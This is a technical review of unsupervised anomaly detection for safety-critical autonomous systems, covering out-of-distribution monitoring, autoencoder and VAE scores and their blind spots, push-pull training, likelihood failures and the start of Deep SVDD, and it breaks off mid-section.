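# Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems: Autoencoders, Deep One-Class Methods and Contrastive Scoring

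## What an anomaly monitor does in an autonomous system

An anomaly monitor watches the inputs of an autonomous system during operation and raises an alarm when it detects an anomaly, meaning an input or event that departs from normal operation, whether the cause is an attack, a fault or an unfamiliar scene. Autonomous cars, drones and robots use neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples, to interpret data from cameras and other sensors. Such a network returns an answer for any image, even one unlike everything in its training data, and typically gives no dependable sign that the answer is poor. The monitor is meant to supply that sign, and it learns to do so from nominal data, which are recordings of normal operation.

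### An emergency brake and its monitor

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, built an example in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A car approaches a stopped car at 90 to 100 km/h from about 100 m away. Twenty times a second, a network estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead from a camera image. A controller uses this estimate and the car's speed to set the braking force, with the goal of stopping 1 to 3 m short of the obstacle. The network was trained on 8,160 images, with the simulator's rain setting varied randomly between 0 and 20 on a scale of 0 to 100. Its average error on test images was 0.56 m.

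The rain setting changes only the image and doesn't make the simulated road more slippery, so heavier rain can endanger the car only by making the distance estimate less accurate. In one simulated run, the error reached almost 11 m and the car hit the one in front. A second network therefore processes the same images. It learned from the same 8,160 images as the first, but it produces a number for how far the current image departs from them. When the numbers stay high, the monitor raises an alarm so that the system can switch to a different controller or call on a human supervisor.

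The monitor's alarm warns that the distance estimate may have a large error. The monitor does not correct the estimate, and it never has access to the true distance. How the system should respond to an alarm is a separate design problem. It is difficult because at these speeds an unbraked car covers the 100 m in about four seconds, which leaves a human little time to take over.

### Why the training data hold only normal operation

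Training an ordinary classifier to tell normal images from anomalies requires plenty of both. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, explain that this rarely works because labelled anomalies often do not exist, and the few that do seldom represent everything that could go wrong. Images of normal driving have something in common, but anomalies are open-ended, so a classifier trained on fog and dirty lenses may be of no use against lines that an attacker paints on the road. Collecting more examples can also be expensive and dangerous, as Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, because some of the scenarios end in serious accidents.

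The alternative is to model normality and treat large departures from it as anomalies. Ruff and colleagues put this in terms of probability. Let p⁺(x) be the probability density of input x under normal operation. The anomalies are then the inputs in the low-density region,

A = { x : p⁺(x) ≤ τ },

for some small threshold τ. Nothing in this definition requires a description of the anomalies. It does require that normal data concentrate in a limited region of the space of possible inputs, which Ruff and colleagues call the concentration assumption. They also warn that normal data can vary so much that the differences among normal examples exceed the distance to an anomaly, and that normality itself can shift when lighting or recording equipment changes. Both troubles are familiar on a road.

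Ruff and colleagues acknowledge that adding known anomalies to the training data, where they are available, can improve detection considerably. Hodge and colleagues likewise report that detectors trained with full labels tend to outperform those trained without them. But they add that a detector trained on few examples may do well on the kinds of anomaly in its training data and badly on new kinds, which a safety monitor is in large part meant to detect.

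### Two meanings of "unsupervised"

Researchers disagree about what to call training a monitor on normal data without any anomaly labels. This report calls it "unsupervised", as do Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, who apply the word to monitors whose designers have no examples of unsafe inputs. Goldstein and Uchida (2016), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Multivariate Data*, call it "semi-supervised" or "one-class", because someone has to confirm that the training data are normal, which is a form of labelling. Hodge and colleagues also say "semi-supervised". Ruff and colleagues find that usage confusing and reserve "semi-supervised" for training on a large amount of unlabelled data plus a few labelled examples, including anomalies.

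Goldstein and Uchida prefer the strict sense of "unsupervised", in which a method receives a single unlabelled dataset and must find the anomalies in it. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) similarly distinguishes novelty detection and one-class classification, which assume entirely normal training data, from anomaly detection proper, which allows for some unlabelled anomalies in that data. The one-class task is generally easier, according to *On the evaluation of outlier detection and one-class classification*, and results from the two settings are not directly comparable.

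Nobody inspects every frame of a thousand hours of driving, so in practice a "nominal" recording may well contain a smeared lens or a near miss. Ruff and colleagues model this contamination as a mixture, (1 − η)P⁺ + ηP⁻, where P⁺ is the distribution of normal data, P⁻ is the distribution of anomalies and η is the share of anomalies in the mixture. The larger η is, the more the learned boundary expands to include events that should trigger an alarm.

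### Unfamiliar, out of domain, wrong, dangerous

Four conditions often pass for one another in discussions of monitoring. The braking example separates them, if one supposes that its designers had specified the brake for rain settings up to 40. (Cai and Koutsoukos set no such limit; the figure is only an illustration.)

| Condition | Meaning | In the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the training data, or out-of-distribution (OOD) | The input comes from a different probability distribution than the training data | The rain setting is 30, and training stopped at 20 |
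| Outside the operational design domain (ODD) | The system is running in conditions for which nobody specified it | The rain setting is 60 |
| Error | The controlled system gets this input wrong | The distance estimate is 5 m too long |
| Hazard | The state of the whole system can lead to harm | The estimate is 5 m too long, and the car is about to stop 2 m short of the obstacle |

The operational design domain is a specified set of operating conditions. BSI's vocabulary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) uses the definition in the automotive standard SAE J3016 and lists weather, geography, time of day and features of the road or traffic among the possible restrictions. Under safety guidance from the University of York, a vehicle should detect when those conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, for example by handing control to a driver.

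Hodge and colleagues draw the conditions as nested regions. The outermost region, W, is everything the system could meet in the world. C, the ODD, lies inside W. M, the part of the ODD that the trained model covers, lies inside C and has holes, labelled B. Their example is a traffic sign detector for the European market. A Chinese traffic sign falls outside C because the detector wasn't built for it. A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images falls inside C, because the system should handle it, but outside M, because the model had too little data to learn it. A hole B arises when the training images include a sign but the model still fails to learn it, for instance because the engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

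Region B is difficult for a monitor that learns from nominal data. The monitor may flag the Chinese sign and the rare sign, because both look unusual next to the training images, but the sign in region B looks ordinary because it was in those images.

In practice, the regions may not nest this neatly. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, also draw the training distribution inside the ODD, but note that in theory neither has to contain the other. They checked the 12,212 training images in a public dataset for detecting runways from a landing aircraft against the position and attitude limits of their ODD. Only 7,868 of them, about 64%, fell inside. A detector trained on the full set would have learned to treat thousands of views outside the ODD as familiar.

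A classifier can also be wrong on familiar inputs and right on unfamiliar ones. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one, and measured how many of an image classifier's mistakes it would catch. They used 27 test collections and two network designs. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes of object, the median share of mistakes caught was below 93%, and the missed mistakes were all on familiar images. The share was lower for altered or attacked images. The perfect detector also rejected many altered images that the classifier got right. They conclude that researchers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches.

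They also object that nobody can say exactly where "out-of-distribution" (OOD) begins. When they doubled the brightness of a set of test images, a classifier's accuracy fell from about 94% to 80%, but it is not obvious whether those images count as OOD. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) goes further and calls the term a misnomer for many applications, since it is generally unclear which distribution to check a sample against. It proposes a definition based on performance, in which a sample is in-distribution if one can rely on the model's prediction for it. That fits what a safety engineer wants to know, but a monitor that receives only images cannot measure reliability directly and has to use unfamiliarity as a proxy.

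How reliably an anomaly indicates an error depends on the case. In their runway test, Dario and colleagues ran three monitors in sequence: a rule-based check of the aircraft's position and attitude against the ODD, a check of simple image properties such as brightness against the training data, and a check of the runway detector's internal features for signs of failure. The detector erred on about 20% of 2,212 test images. Each monitor alone caught between a fifth and a quarter of those errors, and all three together caught nearly half, so they largely caught different errors. But together they also rejected almost four in ten of the images that the detector had handled correctly, or 31% of all images.

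Whether an error is hazardous depends on the whole system and its situation. Overestimating a distance by 5 m matters little at 90 m if the next frames correct it, but it matters a great deal in the last few metres. Underestimating it by 5 m makes the car stop early. Hodge and colleagues therefore criticise researchers who equate "in-distribution" with safe and "out-of-distribution" with unsafe. A system can pass through an unfamiliar scene without harm, and it can be unsafe well inside its ODD. But an unfamiliar input removes the grounds for assuming that earlier test results still apply.

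### Changed appearance and new content

Inputs can be unfamiliar in two ways. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but the relation p(y|x) between an input and its correct label y does not. For example, rain, darkness, blur or a noisy sensor changes how a scene looks while the things in it stay the same. A semantic shift brings in new content, such as a kind of object that never appeared in training. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a blurred road sign and a sign that the system has never seen, and observe that a vehicle may need to handle the two differently. It might slow down for the blurred sign until the view clears, but slowing down will not enable it to interpret the unfamiliar one.

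The distinction also affects how hard detection is. Heavy rain alters pixels all over the image, and simple statistics such as brightness or contrast may reveal it. New content can be much harder to detect. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a monitor whose normal class is cats. A white cat may be closer, pixel by pixel, to a white dog than to other cats. To flag the dog, the monitor must learn features that capture what makes an animal a cat, using training data that contains no dogs.

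A classifier is always wrong about an object whose class is not among its labels. A distance estimator outputs a number of metres, so it may still be right about an unfamiliar object, such as a fallen ladder. In that case, an alarm about the ladder would be correct if it is meant to indicate unfamiliar input, but false if it is meant to indicate a bad estimate.

### Scores, thresholds and measures

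Most monitors give each input a numerical anomaly score. In this report, a higher score means a less normal input. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Goldstein and Uchida prefer scores to yes-or-no labels because scores also rank inputs by how abnormal they are. Choosing a threshold that keeps false alarms within a known limit is a separate statistical problem.

The false alarm rate is the share of normal cases in which the monitor raises an alarm, so it depends on whether a case is a single frame or a whole run. One braking run in the simulator lasted 7 seconds, or 140 frames. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of normal frames, and frames were independent, about 76% of normal runs of this length would contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁴⁰ ≈ 0.76). Successive frames resemble each other, so false alarms tend to cluster and the real figure would be lower,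 but a rate that looks small per frame can still be intolerable per run. Cai and Koutsoukos count false alarms per run.

Detection delay is the time from the start of an anomaly to the alarm. In the braking example, the anomaly starts when the rain setting passes 20. A delay of 20 frames is one second, during which a car at 97 km/h travels about 27 m, more than a quarter of the original gap.

To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers mostly use AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Take three normal inputs with scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two anomalies with scores 0.5 and 0.9. That makes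 3 × 2 = 6 pairs of one normal input and one anomaly. The anomaly at 0.9 beats all three normal inputs. The anomaly at 0.5 beats two and loses to the one at 0.6. So the anomalies win 5 of 6 pairs, and

AUROC = 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

(A tie would count as half a win.) With a threshold of 0.4, this monitor catches both anomalies but wrongly flags one of the three normal inputs, while with 0.7 it raises no false alarms but misses one anomaly. The AUROC is 0.83 whichever threshold is used, so an operator cannot use it to predict how often the alarm will sound. It also depends heavily on which anomalies the tester picked, and would be 1 without the anomaly that scored 0.5.

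### Three ways to obtain a score

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. Its anomaly score is the reconstruction error, the difference between the original and the rebuilt version, which should be larger for inputs unlike the training data. A deep one-class method trains a network to map normal inputs close to a fixed centre in a space of learned features and scores a new input by its distance from that centre. A contrastive method trains a network to compute a vector of features, called an embedding, for each input, so that altered copies of the same input have embeddings close together and different inputs have embeddings far apart. It scores a new input by how much its embedding differs from those of normal examples.

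## Autoencoders: scoring an input by how badly it is rebuilt

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks that train together. The encoder turns an input x, such as a camera image, into a shorter list of numbers z, known as the latent code. The decoder turns z back into an image x̂ of the original size. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the average squared reconstruction error over the n nominal training inputs,

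(1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖²,

where ‖·‖² adds up the squared differences over all pixels. The anomaly score of a new input is its own squared error, s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖².

Without any restriction, the networks would do best by copying their input. Copying gives zero error on both normal images and anomalies, so the score could not tell them apart. The usual restriction is a bottleneck, meaning a code much shorter than the input. It relies on what Ruff and colleagues call the manifold assumption, that normal data vary in far fewer ways than they have coordinates. Two photographs of an empty road from the same camera may differ in every pixel, yet a few factors such as the light, the bend of the road and the car's position in its lane account for most of the difference. A code with room for those factors can rebuild a normal image, and the designer hopes it is too short to also encode an anomaly such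 as a fallen ladder.

### The variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder (VAE) assigns each input a probability distribution over codes, whereas a plain autoencoder assigns it a single code. The VAE's encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each entry of the code, called a latent variable. During training, the program draws a code z at random from this distribution, q(z|x), and passes it to the decoder, which outputs the parameters of a distribution p(x|z) over images. The program computes the draw as z = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise, so that gradients can pass through the random step.

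The purpose of training is to make the nominal data probable under the model, that is, to raise log p(x). Computing p(x) exactly would mean averaging p(x|z) over every code that the prior p(z), usually a standard normal distribution, could produce. That is infeasible for a large network, so training maximises a lower bound instead, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

L(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)), with z drawn from q(z|x).

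The first term rewards accurate rebuilding by measuring how probable the decoder makes x, averaged over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution for x. If the decoder is Gaussian with a fixed variance of 1, this term is −½‖x − x̂‖² plus a constant, so it again measures squared error.

The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are equal. For one latent variable and a standard normal prior,

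KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

The KL penalty is zero for a latent variable with μ = 0 and σ = 1, and about 2.3 for one with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5. Training therefore moves a latent variable away from the prior only when this reduces the reconstruction loss by more than it increases the penalty.

The gap between the bound and the true value has an exact form, which *Novel Applications for VAE-based Anomaly Detection Systems* (2022) gives in rearranged form:

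log p(x) = L(x) + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)).

Here p(z|x) is the true posterior, the distribution of codes that could have produced x. A KL divergence is never negative, so L(x) never exceeds log p(x). Training narrows the gap only on nominal data, so on an unfamiliar image the encoder's approximation may be far from the true posterior, and L(x) may be a poor estimate of log p(x).

### Four scores from one network

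A trained VAE offers several anomaly scores, and they can rank the same inputs differently.

| Score | Formula | High when |
|---|---|---|
| Squared reconstruction error | ‖x − x̂‖² | The rebuilt input differs from the original |
| Negative reconstruction probability | −E[log p(x\|z)] | The difference is large for the variance that the decoder predicts |
| KL term | KL(q(z\|x) ‖ p(z)) | The code's distribution departs from the prior |
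| Negative likelihood bound | Sum of the two rows above | Either of those two is high |

The second score comes from *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability* (An and Cho, 2015). The monitor draws several codes for an input. For each code, the decoder outputs a mean and a variance for every pixel or sensor reading, and the monitor averages how probable the original input is under them. Suppose two sensor readings are each reconstructed with an error of 0.5, and the decoder predicts a standard deviation σ of 1 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The squared error is the same for both. In the Gaussian log-probability, the penalty for the error is ½(0.5/σ)², which is 0.125 for the first reading and 12.5 for the second. A further term, ln σ, reduces the second penalty by about 2.3. Dividing by σ also lets one score combine metres, degrees and volts without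 hand-chosen weights.

An and Cho also argue that thresholds become more objective, because a probability of 1% means the same in any dataset. For continuous data this doesn't hold. The decoder then yields a probability density, which can exceed 1 and changes with the unit of measurement, so the threshold still has to come from held-out normal data. (One sentence in their paper also states that a high reconstruction probability marks an anomaly. Their algorithm correctly flags low values.)

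The predicted variance is also a weak point. *Automated Antenna Testing Using Encoder-Decoder-based Anomaly Detection* (2021) warns that it is hard to learn and can make the reconstruction probability fail. Inputs that are only partly abnormal cause another problem. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Variational Auto-Encoder for Seasonal KPIs in Web Applications* (2018) notes that a few anomalous values in a window of time-series data shift the code for the whole window and so distort the score.

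*Variational autoencoders for anomaly detection in choice modelling datasets* (2026) still uses the likelihood bound, scoring each observation by the sum of the negative log reconstruction probability and the KL term. *Likelihood Regret* (2020) explains that the likelihood itself has to be estimated, usually with a tighter bound that weights many codes by importance. Another way to estimate it is to draw codes from the prior and average p(x|z). Ruff and colleagues find this attractive in theory but report that it tends to detect anomalies less well than the reconstruction probability.

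### How a β-VAE detector picks the variables to watch

Computing the KL term requires only the encoder, which saves memory and computing time on board a vehicle. Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, used the term to build a detector for a simulated car. A β-VAE multiplies the KL term in the training objective by a factor β. With β above 1, training penalizes information in the code more heavily, which can push the network to concentrate it in a few latent variables. Ideally, each of these variables responds to only one feature of the scene, such as rain, a property called disentanglement.

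They searched for the β and the number of latent variables that came closest to this ideal, and settled on β = 1.4 with 30 variables. Their score measures how much more information the most informative variable carries about a feature than the second most informative one. It would reach 1 if each feature had one variable that determined it and no other variable carried information about it. The best score in their search was 0.0018, so the separation was slight.

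The next step picks the variables to watch:

1. Group the training scenes so that mainly one feature varies within a group. One group had rain settings of 5, 40 and 50%, and the other had brightness settings of 9, 25 and 40%.
2. For each latent variable, compute the KL divergence from the prior on every image, and average its change from one image to the next over a scene.
3. Keep the variables for which this average differs most between the scenes of a group.

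Together, the selections from both groups comprise five of the 30 variables. In operation, the anomaly score is the average KL divergence of those five. The variable that responded most to rain and the one that responded most to brightness are also used separately to indicate whether rain or brightness has changed.

In the comparison that kept everything else equal (30 variables, β = 1), monitoring five chosen variables instead of all 30 raised the F1 score, which combines missed anomalies and false alarms, from 85.9% to 95.8%. It also cut the computing time per image from 379 to 75 milliseconds. However, choosing the variables requires someone to label training images by rain and brightness, though not by whether they are anomalous.

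The score can fall on an anomaly because it measures distance from the prior, and normal codes need not lie near the prior. This happens, for example, if a watched variable has a mean near 2 on normal images and an anomaly moves it to 0. A variable whose distribution equals the prior for every image also carries no information about the image, which undercuts Ramakrishna and colleagues' description of the informative variables as those that cluster near the prior. Step 3, which measures how much each variable responds, is a better justification for their choice.

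### Anomalies that the network rebuilds perfectly

Using reconstruction error as an anomaly score assumes that the network rebuilds anomalies worse than normal inputs. But the network is trained only on normal inputs, and this training does not constrain how well it rebuilds others. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) revisits a proof that the assumption fails for linear models, then looks for the same failure in nonlinear ones.

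The proof starts with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the d directions in which the data vary most and projects every input onto them. Write inputs as row vectors, measured from the data's mean, and let the columns of V be the d directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, so that VᵀV = I. The rebuilt input is x̂ = xVVᵀ. Now take any list c of d numbers and construct the input a = cVᵀ. Then

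aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a.

PCA reconstructs *a* with zero error. The length of *a* equals that of *c*, which can be arbitrarily large. Since the training set is finite, a large enough *c* puts *a* farther than any chosen distance from every training point.

The same result holds for a linear autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder are each a single matrix. At the optimum, the encoder is VC and the decoder is C⁻¹Vᵀ for some invertible matrix C, so their product is VVᵀ, the same projection as before. Adding bias terms to the layers only reproduces the subtraction of the mean.

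For example, suppose all normal points lie on the diagonal between (1, 1) and (5, 5), and the code is a single number. The best linear autoencoder projects every point onto the diagonal.

- The point (2, 3) comes back as (2.5, 2.5). Its squared error is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.
- The point (100, 100) comes back as (100, 100). Its squared error is 0.

With a threshold of 0.1, the monitor raises an alarm for a point 0.7 away from the nearest normal value but not for one more than 130 away, because the reconstruction error measures only a point's distance from the line, not its position along it.

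One remedy is to look at the code as well. Here the code is the position along the diagonal, which is between 1.4 and 7.1 for normal points and 141 for (100, 100). Zong and colleagues (2018) fit a mixture of Gaussians in the latent space to flag inputs whose codes fall where normal codes are rare. This would catch (100, 100), but used alone it would miss (2, 3), which has the same code as the normal point (2.5, 2.5). Bouman and Heskes conclude from their experiments that distances and densities in latent space do not always help, since an anomaly can share its code with normal data.

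Gong and colleagues (2019) proposed a memory module that restricts the decoder instead. The network stores a set of codes typical of normal data and rebuilds each input from a weighted average of them. No average of codes between 1.4 and 7.1 can reach 141, so (100, 100) would be rebuilt as a point no farther out than (5, 5), with a huge error. But according to Bouman and Heskes, the module makes the network much worse at rebuilding in general and harder to train.

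### Do nonlinear autoencoders fail in the same way?

Practical autoencoders are nonlinear, and most use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The nonlinearity changes little on the diagonal data, because a ReLU unit that is active for every normal point stays active farther out in the same direction and behaves like a linear unit there.

Bouman and Heskes trained small networks on two-dimensional data and mapped the error over the surrounding plane. With a single cluster of 100 points, a ReLU autoencoder reconstructed points almost perfectly in a zone well outside the data. The error there was lower than in much of the region containing the normal points. The same happened with points along a curve, even in a much larger network. Their explanation is that beyond the edge of the data no unit switches on or off, so the whole network acts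 as a linear map. The earlier argument then applies, but only approximately, because the encoder and decoder may not match there. If they don't, the error eventually grows.

Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, did better. With one cluster of data, the region of low error ended at the edge of the data, but with two clusters, error was also low in a band between them. Sigmoid units also make deep networks hard to train, so few designers would choose them for a camera monitor.

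The authors then trained an image autoencoder with a two-number code on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits. They decoded a grid of codes into artificial images, ran these through the autoencoder and looked for low errors. One image, which shared some strokes with the training digits but resembled none of them, had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. A second network, trained on 0 and 1, rebuilt a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for its training images. A two-number code is far too short to copy an image, so an oversized bottleneck cannot be the cause of these low errors.

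The decoder generated these images, so they are where low errors are most likely. They show that blind spots exist and that an attacker could search for them, but not how often a camera would encounter one by accident. Not every low-error region is harmful. One that Bouman and Heskes examined corresponded to a slanted 1, which is a normal but uncommon way to write the digit. The failures also appeared or disappeared depending on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and sometimes from one pass through the training data to the next.

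That inconsistency is itself a problem for a safety monitor, because two networks with the same design and training data may have different blind spots, and error on held-out normal data does not reveal them. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for blind spots before use. Checking a grid of codes is enough when the code has two numbers. For longer codes, they suggest using optimisation to look for decoded samples with low error.

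### Too much capacity and too little

The failures so far come from a network that can rebuild too much. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, set out a geometric account that also covers the opposite case, a network that cannot rebuild all of the normal data. They treat normal data as several groups, each of which lies on its own line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space. (For curved data the description holds only locally.) From these they define three sets: the meet W contains the points common to all groups, the union U contains the points of any group, and the join V is the smallest flat space that contains every group. W lies inside U and U lies inside V. The distance from a point to a larger set can only be smaller or equal, so for every input s

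dist(s, V) ≤ dist(s, U) ≤ dist(s, W).

For example, suppose one normal group lies on the x-axis of three-dimensional space and another on the y-axis. The union is the two axes, the join is the xy-plane, and the meet is the origin.

| Point | Distance to join | Distance to union | Distance to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0), normal | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 0), anomaly | 0 | 1 | 1.4 |
| (0, 0, 2), anomaly | 2 | 2 | 2 |

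A network that can produce every point of the join, the plane containing both axes, gives the anomaly (1, 1, 0) a score of zero, the same as a normal point. Yamaç and colleagues call this join blindness. A network that can produce only the meet, the point where the axes cross, gives the normal point a higher score than either anomaly. Only the union, which consists of the two axes themselves, separates the normal point from both anomalies. No linear autoencoder can produce exactly the union, because its range is a flat space, and any flat space that contains both axes contains the whole plane.

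Networks with too little capacity tend towards the meet, the directions of variation shared by all groups in the data, because training to minimise squared error keeps the directions with the most variance. Suppose that nominal driving data come in equal shares from ten kinds of road. Variation found on only one kind contributes a tenth of its variance to the pooled data, while variation common to all ten contributes in full. Under simplifying assumptions about how the groups relate, Yamaç and colleagues prove that a linear autoencoder short of capacity keeps the shared directions first. It then scores an ordinary scene as anomalous because it poorly rebuilds details peculiar to that kind of road.

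The inequality is about distances, and a reconstruction error equals a distance only if the network returns the nearest point it can produce. Otherwise the error is larger. The flat spaces also extend without limit, so the earlier point (100, 100) lies inside their union, and even the ideal network would give it a score of zero. The network could detect that point as anomalous only if its range ended where the normal data end.

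#### The push-pull remedy

The proposed remedy adds artificial disturbances to normal training inputs. Let s be a normal input, s̃ a disturbed copy and ŝ the network's output for s̃. With d as a measure of distance, the extra training loss is

d(ŝ, s) + max(0, α·d(s̃, s) − d(ŝ, s̃)).

The first part pulls the output towards the clean input. Alone, it is the loss of a denoising autoencoder, an older method that trains the network to remove noise. The second part pushes the output away from the disturbed input until their distance is at least α times the distance between the clean and disturbed inputs. Suppose s = (2.5, 2.5), s̃ = (2, 3) and α = 1. A network that copies s̃ incurs a loss of 0.71 from each part, while one that returns (2.5, 2.5) incurs no loss. When α is at most 1, a perfect denoiser already satisfies the second part, so that part matters only while training is incomplete. The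 guarantee covers only the surroundings that the disturbances reach.

An optional second stage, called nested carving, trains another autoencoder in the same way on the codes of the first. It is meant to catch anomalies that the first stage misses. When the normal digits were 4, 5 and 7, the first stage reconstructed an 8 with a large error but a 1 almost intact, and the second stage detected the 1.

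Bouman and Heskes's network reached an AUROC of 0.866 on that digit task. Lengthening its code from two numbers to nine raised this to 0.893, which is consistent with the claim that too little capacity hurts performance. Push-pull training alone added only 0.004, while the complete method, which also masks parts of the input and favours sparse codes, reached 0.929. Plain denoising helped marginally, and adding a second stage to it gave no further gain. The complete method also outperformed earlier autoencoders on standard one-class benchmarks, but there the researchers used validation data that included anomalies to choose which version of the network to keep.

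The gains were much larger in detecting degraded photographs, which is closer to what a vehicle's camera monitor does. The networks trained on sharp, clean images and then had to flag images with noise, blur, rain or underwater haze in 16 test settings.

| AUROC | Plain autoencoder | VAE | Push-pull | Push-pull with second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur (7 settings) | 0.568 | 0.133 | 0.889 | 0.903 |
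| Rain (5) | 0.440 | 0.791 | 0.946 | 0.958 |
| Underwater (3) | 0.295 | 0.449 | 0.967 | 0.985 |
| All 16, including noise | 0.504 | 0.452 | 0.929 | 0.941 |

The training disturbances included artificial blur and noise, so those tests were partly familiar. They included neither rain nor underwater haze.

Both failures show up in the quality of the rebuilt images, which Yamaç and colleagues measured in decibels (an increase of 10 dB means a tenth of the squared error). The plain autoencoder rebuilt clean images at 63.0 dB and the most heavily blurred ones at 62.7 dB. It copied nearly everything, so its score carried almost no information about blur. The VAE rebuilt clean images at only 27.6 dB because it lost fine detail. Blurred images have little fine detail to lose, so it rebuilt them at 37.0 dB, with roughly a ninth of the squared error. Its score therefore ranked blurred images as more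 normal than sharp ones, which is why its AUROC for blur was far below 0.5. With push-pull training, quality fell from 43.4 dB on clean images to 30.5 dB on blurred ones, so blurred images scored as more anomalous, as a monitor needs.

### Why foreign data can have a higher likelihood

Likelihood scores can also fail, even though they estimate p(x) directly and an anomaly is by definition an input with low density. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) found that such models can give foreign data a higher likelihood than their training data. Bouman and Heskes cite this work for VAEs that left some foreign samples entirely undetected. Ruff and colleagues describe the same problem in normalizing flows, which are generative models that compute density exactly, so the gap between a VAE's bound and the true likelihood cannot be the whole explanation.

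Part of the explanation is that the most probable point of a distribution can be quite unlike a typical sample. Suppose that normal inputs have D = 1,000 independent coordinates, each standard normal. The log-density of x is a constant minus ½‖x‖², and for a normal input ‖x‖² is close to 1,000, so the second term is about −500. If foreign inputs have the same mean but half the standard deviation in each coordinate, their ‖x‖² is close to 250 and the second term is about −125. Practically every foreign input then has a higher density than practically every normal one, even though the model's densities are exactly correct. Normal inputs are hardly ever found near the centre because that region, though dense, has very little volume. Foreign images that are smoother or lower in contrast than the training images can also receive higher densities for this reason. A monitor could also raise an alarm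 when the likelihood is unusually high, but this would not catch foreign data whose likelihood falls within the normal range.

Ruff and colleagues later reported evidence that low-level features dominate the likelihood in normalizing flows because of the networks' architecture. For VAEs, Havtorn and colleagues (2021) suggest, in Bouman and Heskes's summary, that the low-level features of normal and foreign data are highly correlated. Edges and textures look much the same in most photographs, so if they account for most of the likelihood, a new kind of object changes it very little.

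Even a perfect density model gives scores that depend on how the data are represented. Suppose a sensor reading x is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so no reading is less normal than another. If an engineer records y = x² instead, the density becomes 1/(2√y), which is 5 for the reading x = 0.1 and about 0.56 for x = 0.9. The second reading now has one ninth the density of the first, although the sensor and the events are the same. A threshold on density therefore depends on the engineer's choice of scale, and collecting more nominal data does not change that.

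## Deep one-class methods: scoring by distance from a centre

A monitor needs neither a rebuilt image nor a density estimate if it knows where the region of normal data ends. Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, draw that boundary as a ball. Their method, SVDD for short, looks for the smallest ball that encloses most of the normal points. It chooses the centre c and radius R that minimise

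R² + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² − R²).

The first term keeps the ball small. The second penalises each training point outside the ball, in proportion to how far its squared distance from the centre exceeds R². A smaller value of the parameter ν, which lies between 0 and 1, makes this penalty larger.

The function φ turns an input into a vector of features. A ball in feature space can correspond to a curved or divided region in the original input space. SVDD never computes the features because it needs only their inner products, which it gets from a formula called a kernel. The Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

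The one-class support vector machine (SVM), which Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999) proposed in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, uses a plane instead of a ball. The plane separates most normal points from the origin of feature space by the widest possible margin. With a Gaussian kernel the two methods are equivalent. Since k(x, x) = 1, every feature vector has length 1, so

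‖φ(x) − c‖² = 1 − 2⟨φ(x), c⟩ + ‖c‖².

The distance depends on the input only through its inner product with c, so a limit on the distance is also a limit on that inner product, and the boundary is a plane.

Both methods work from a table of kernel values for all pairs of training points. The table would need about 67 million entries for the 8,160 images of the braking example, and about 50 trillion for a hundred hours of video at 20 frames per second. Both methods also require choosing features or a kernel that suit camera images.

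### Deep SVDD

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, replaced the fixed feature map with a neural network φ(x; W) and trained its weights W together with the ball. Their soft-boundary objective is

R² + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² − R²) + (λ/2)‖W‖²,

where the last term, weight decay, adds up all squared weights and keeps them small. Their simpler one-class objective has no radius:

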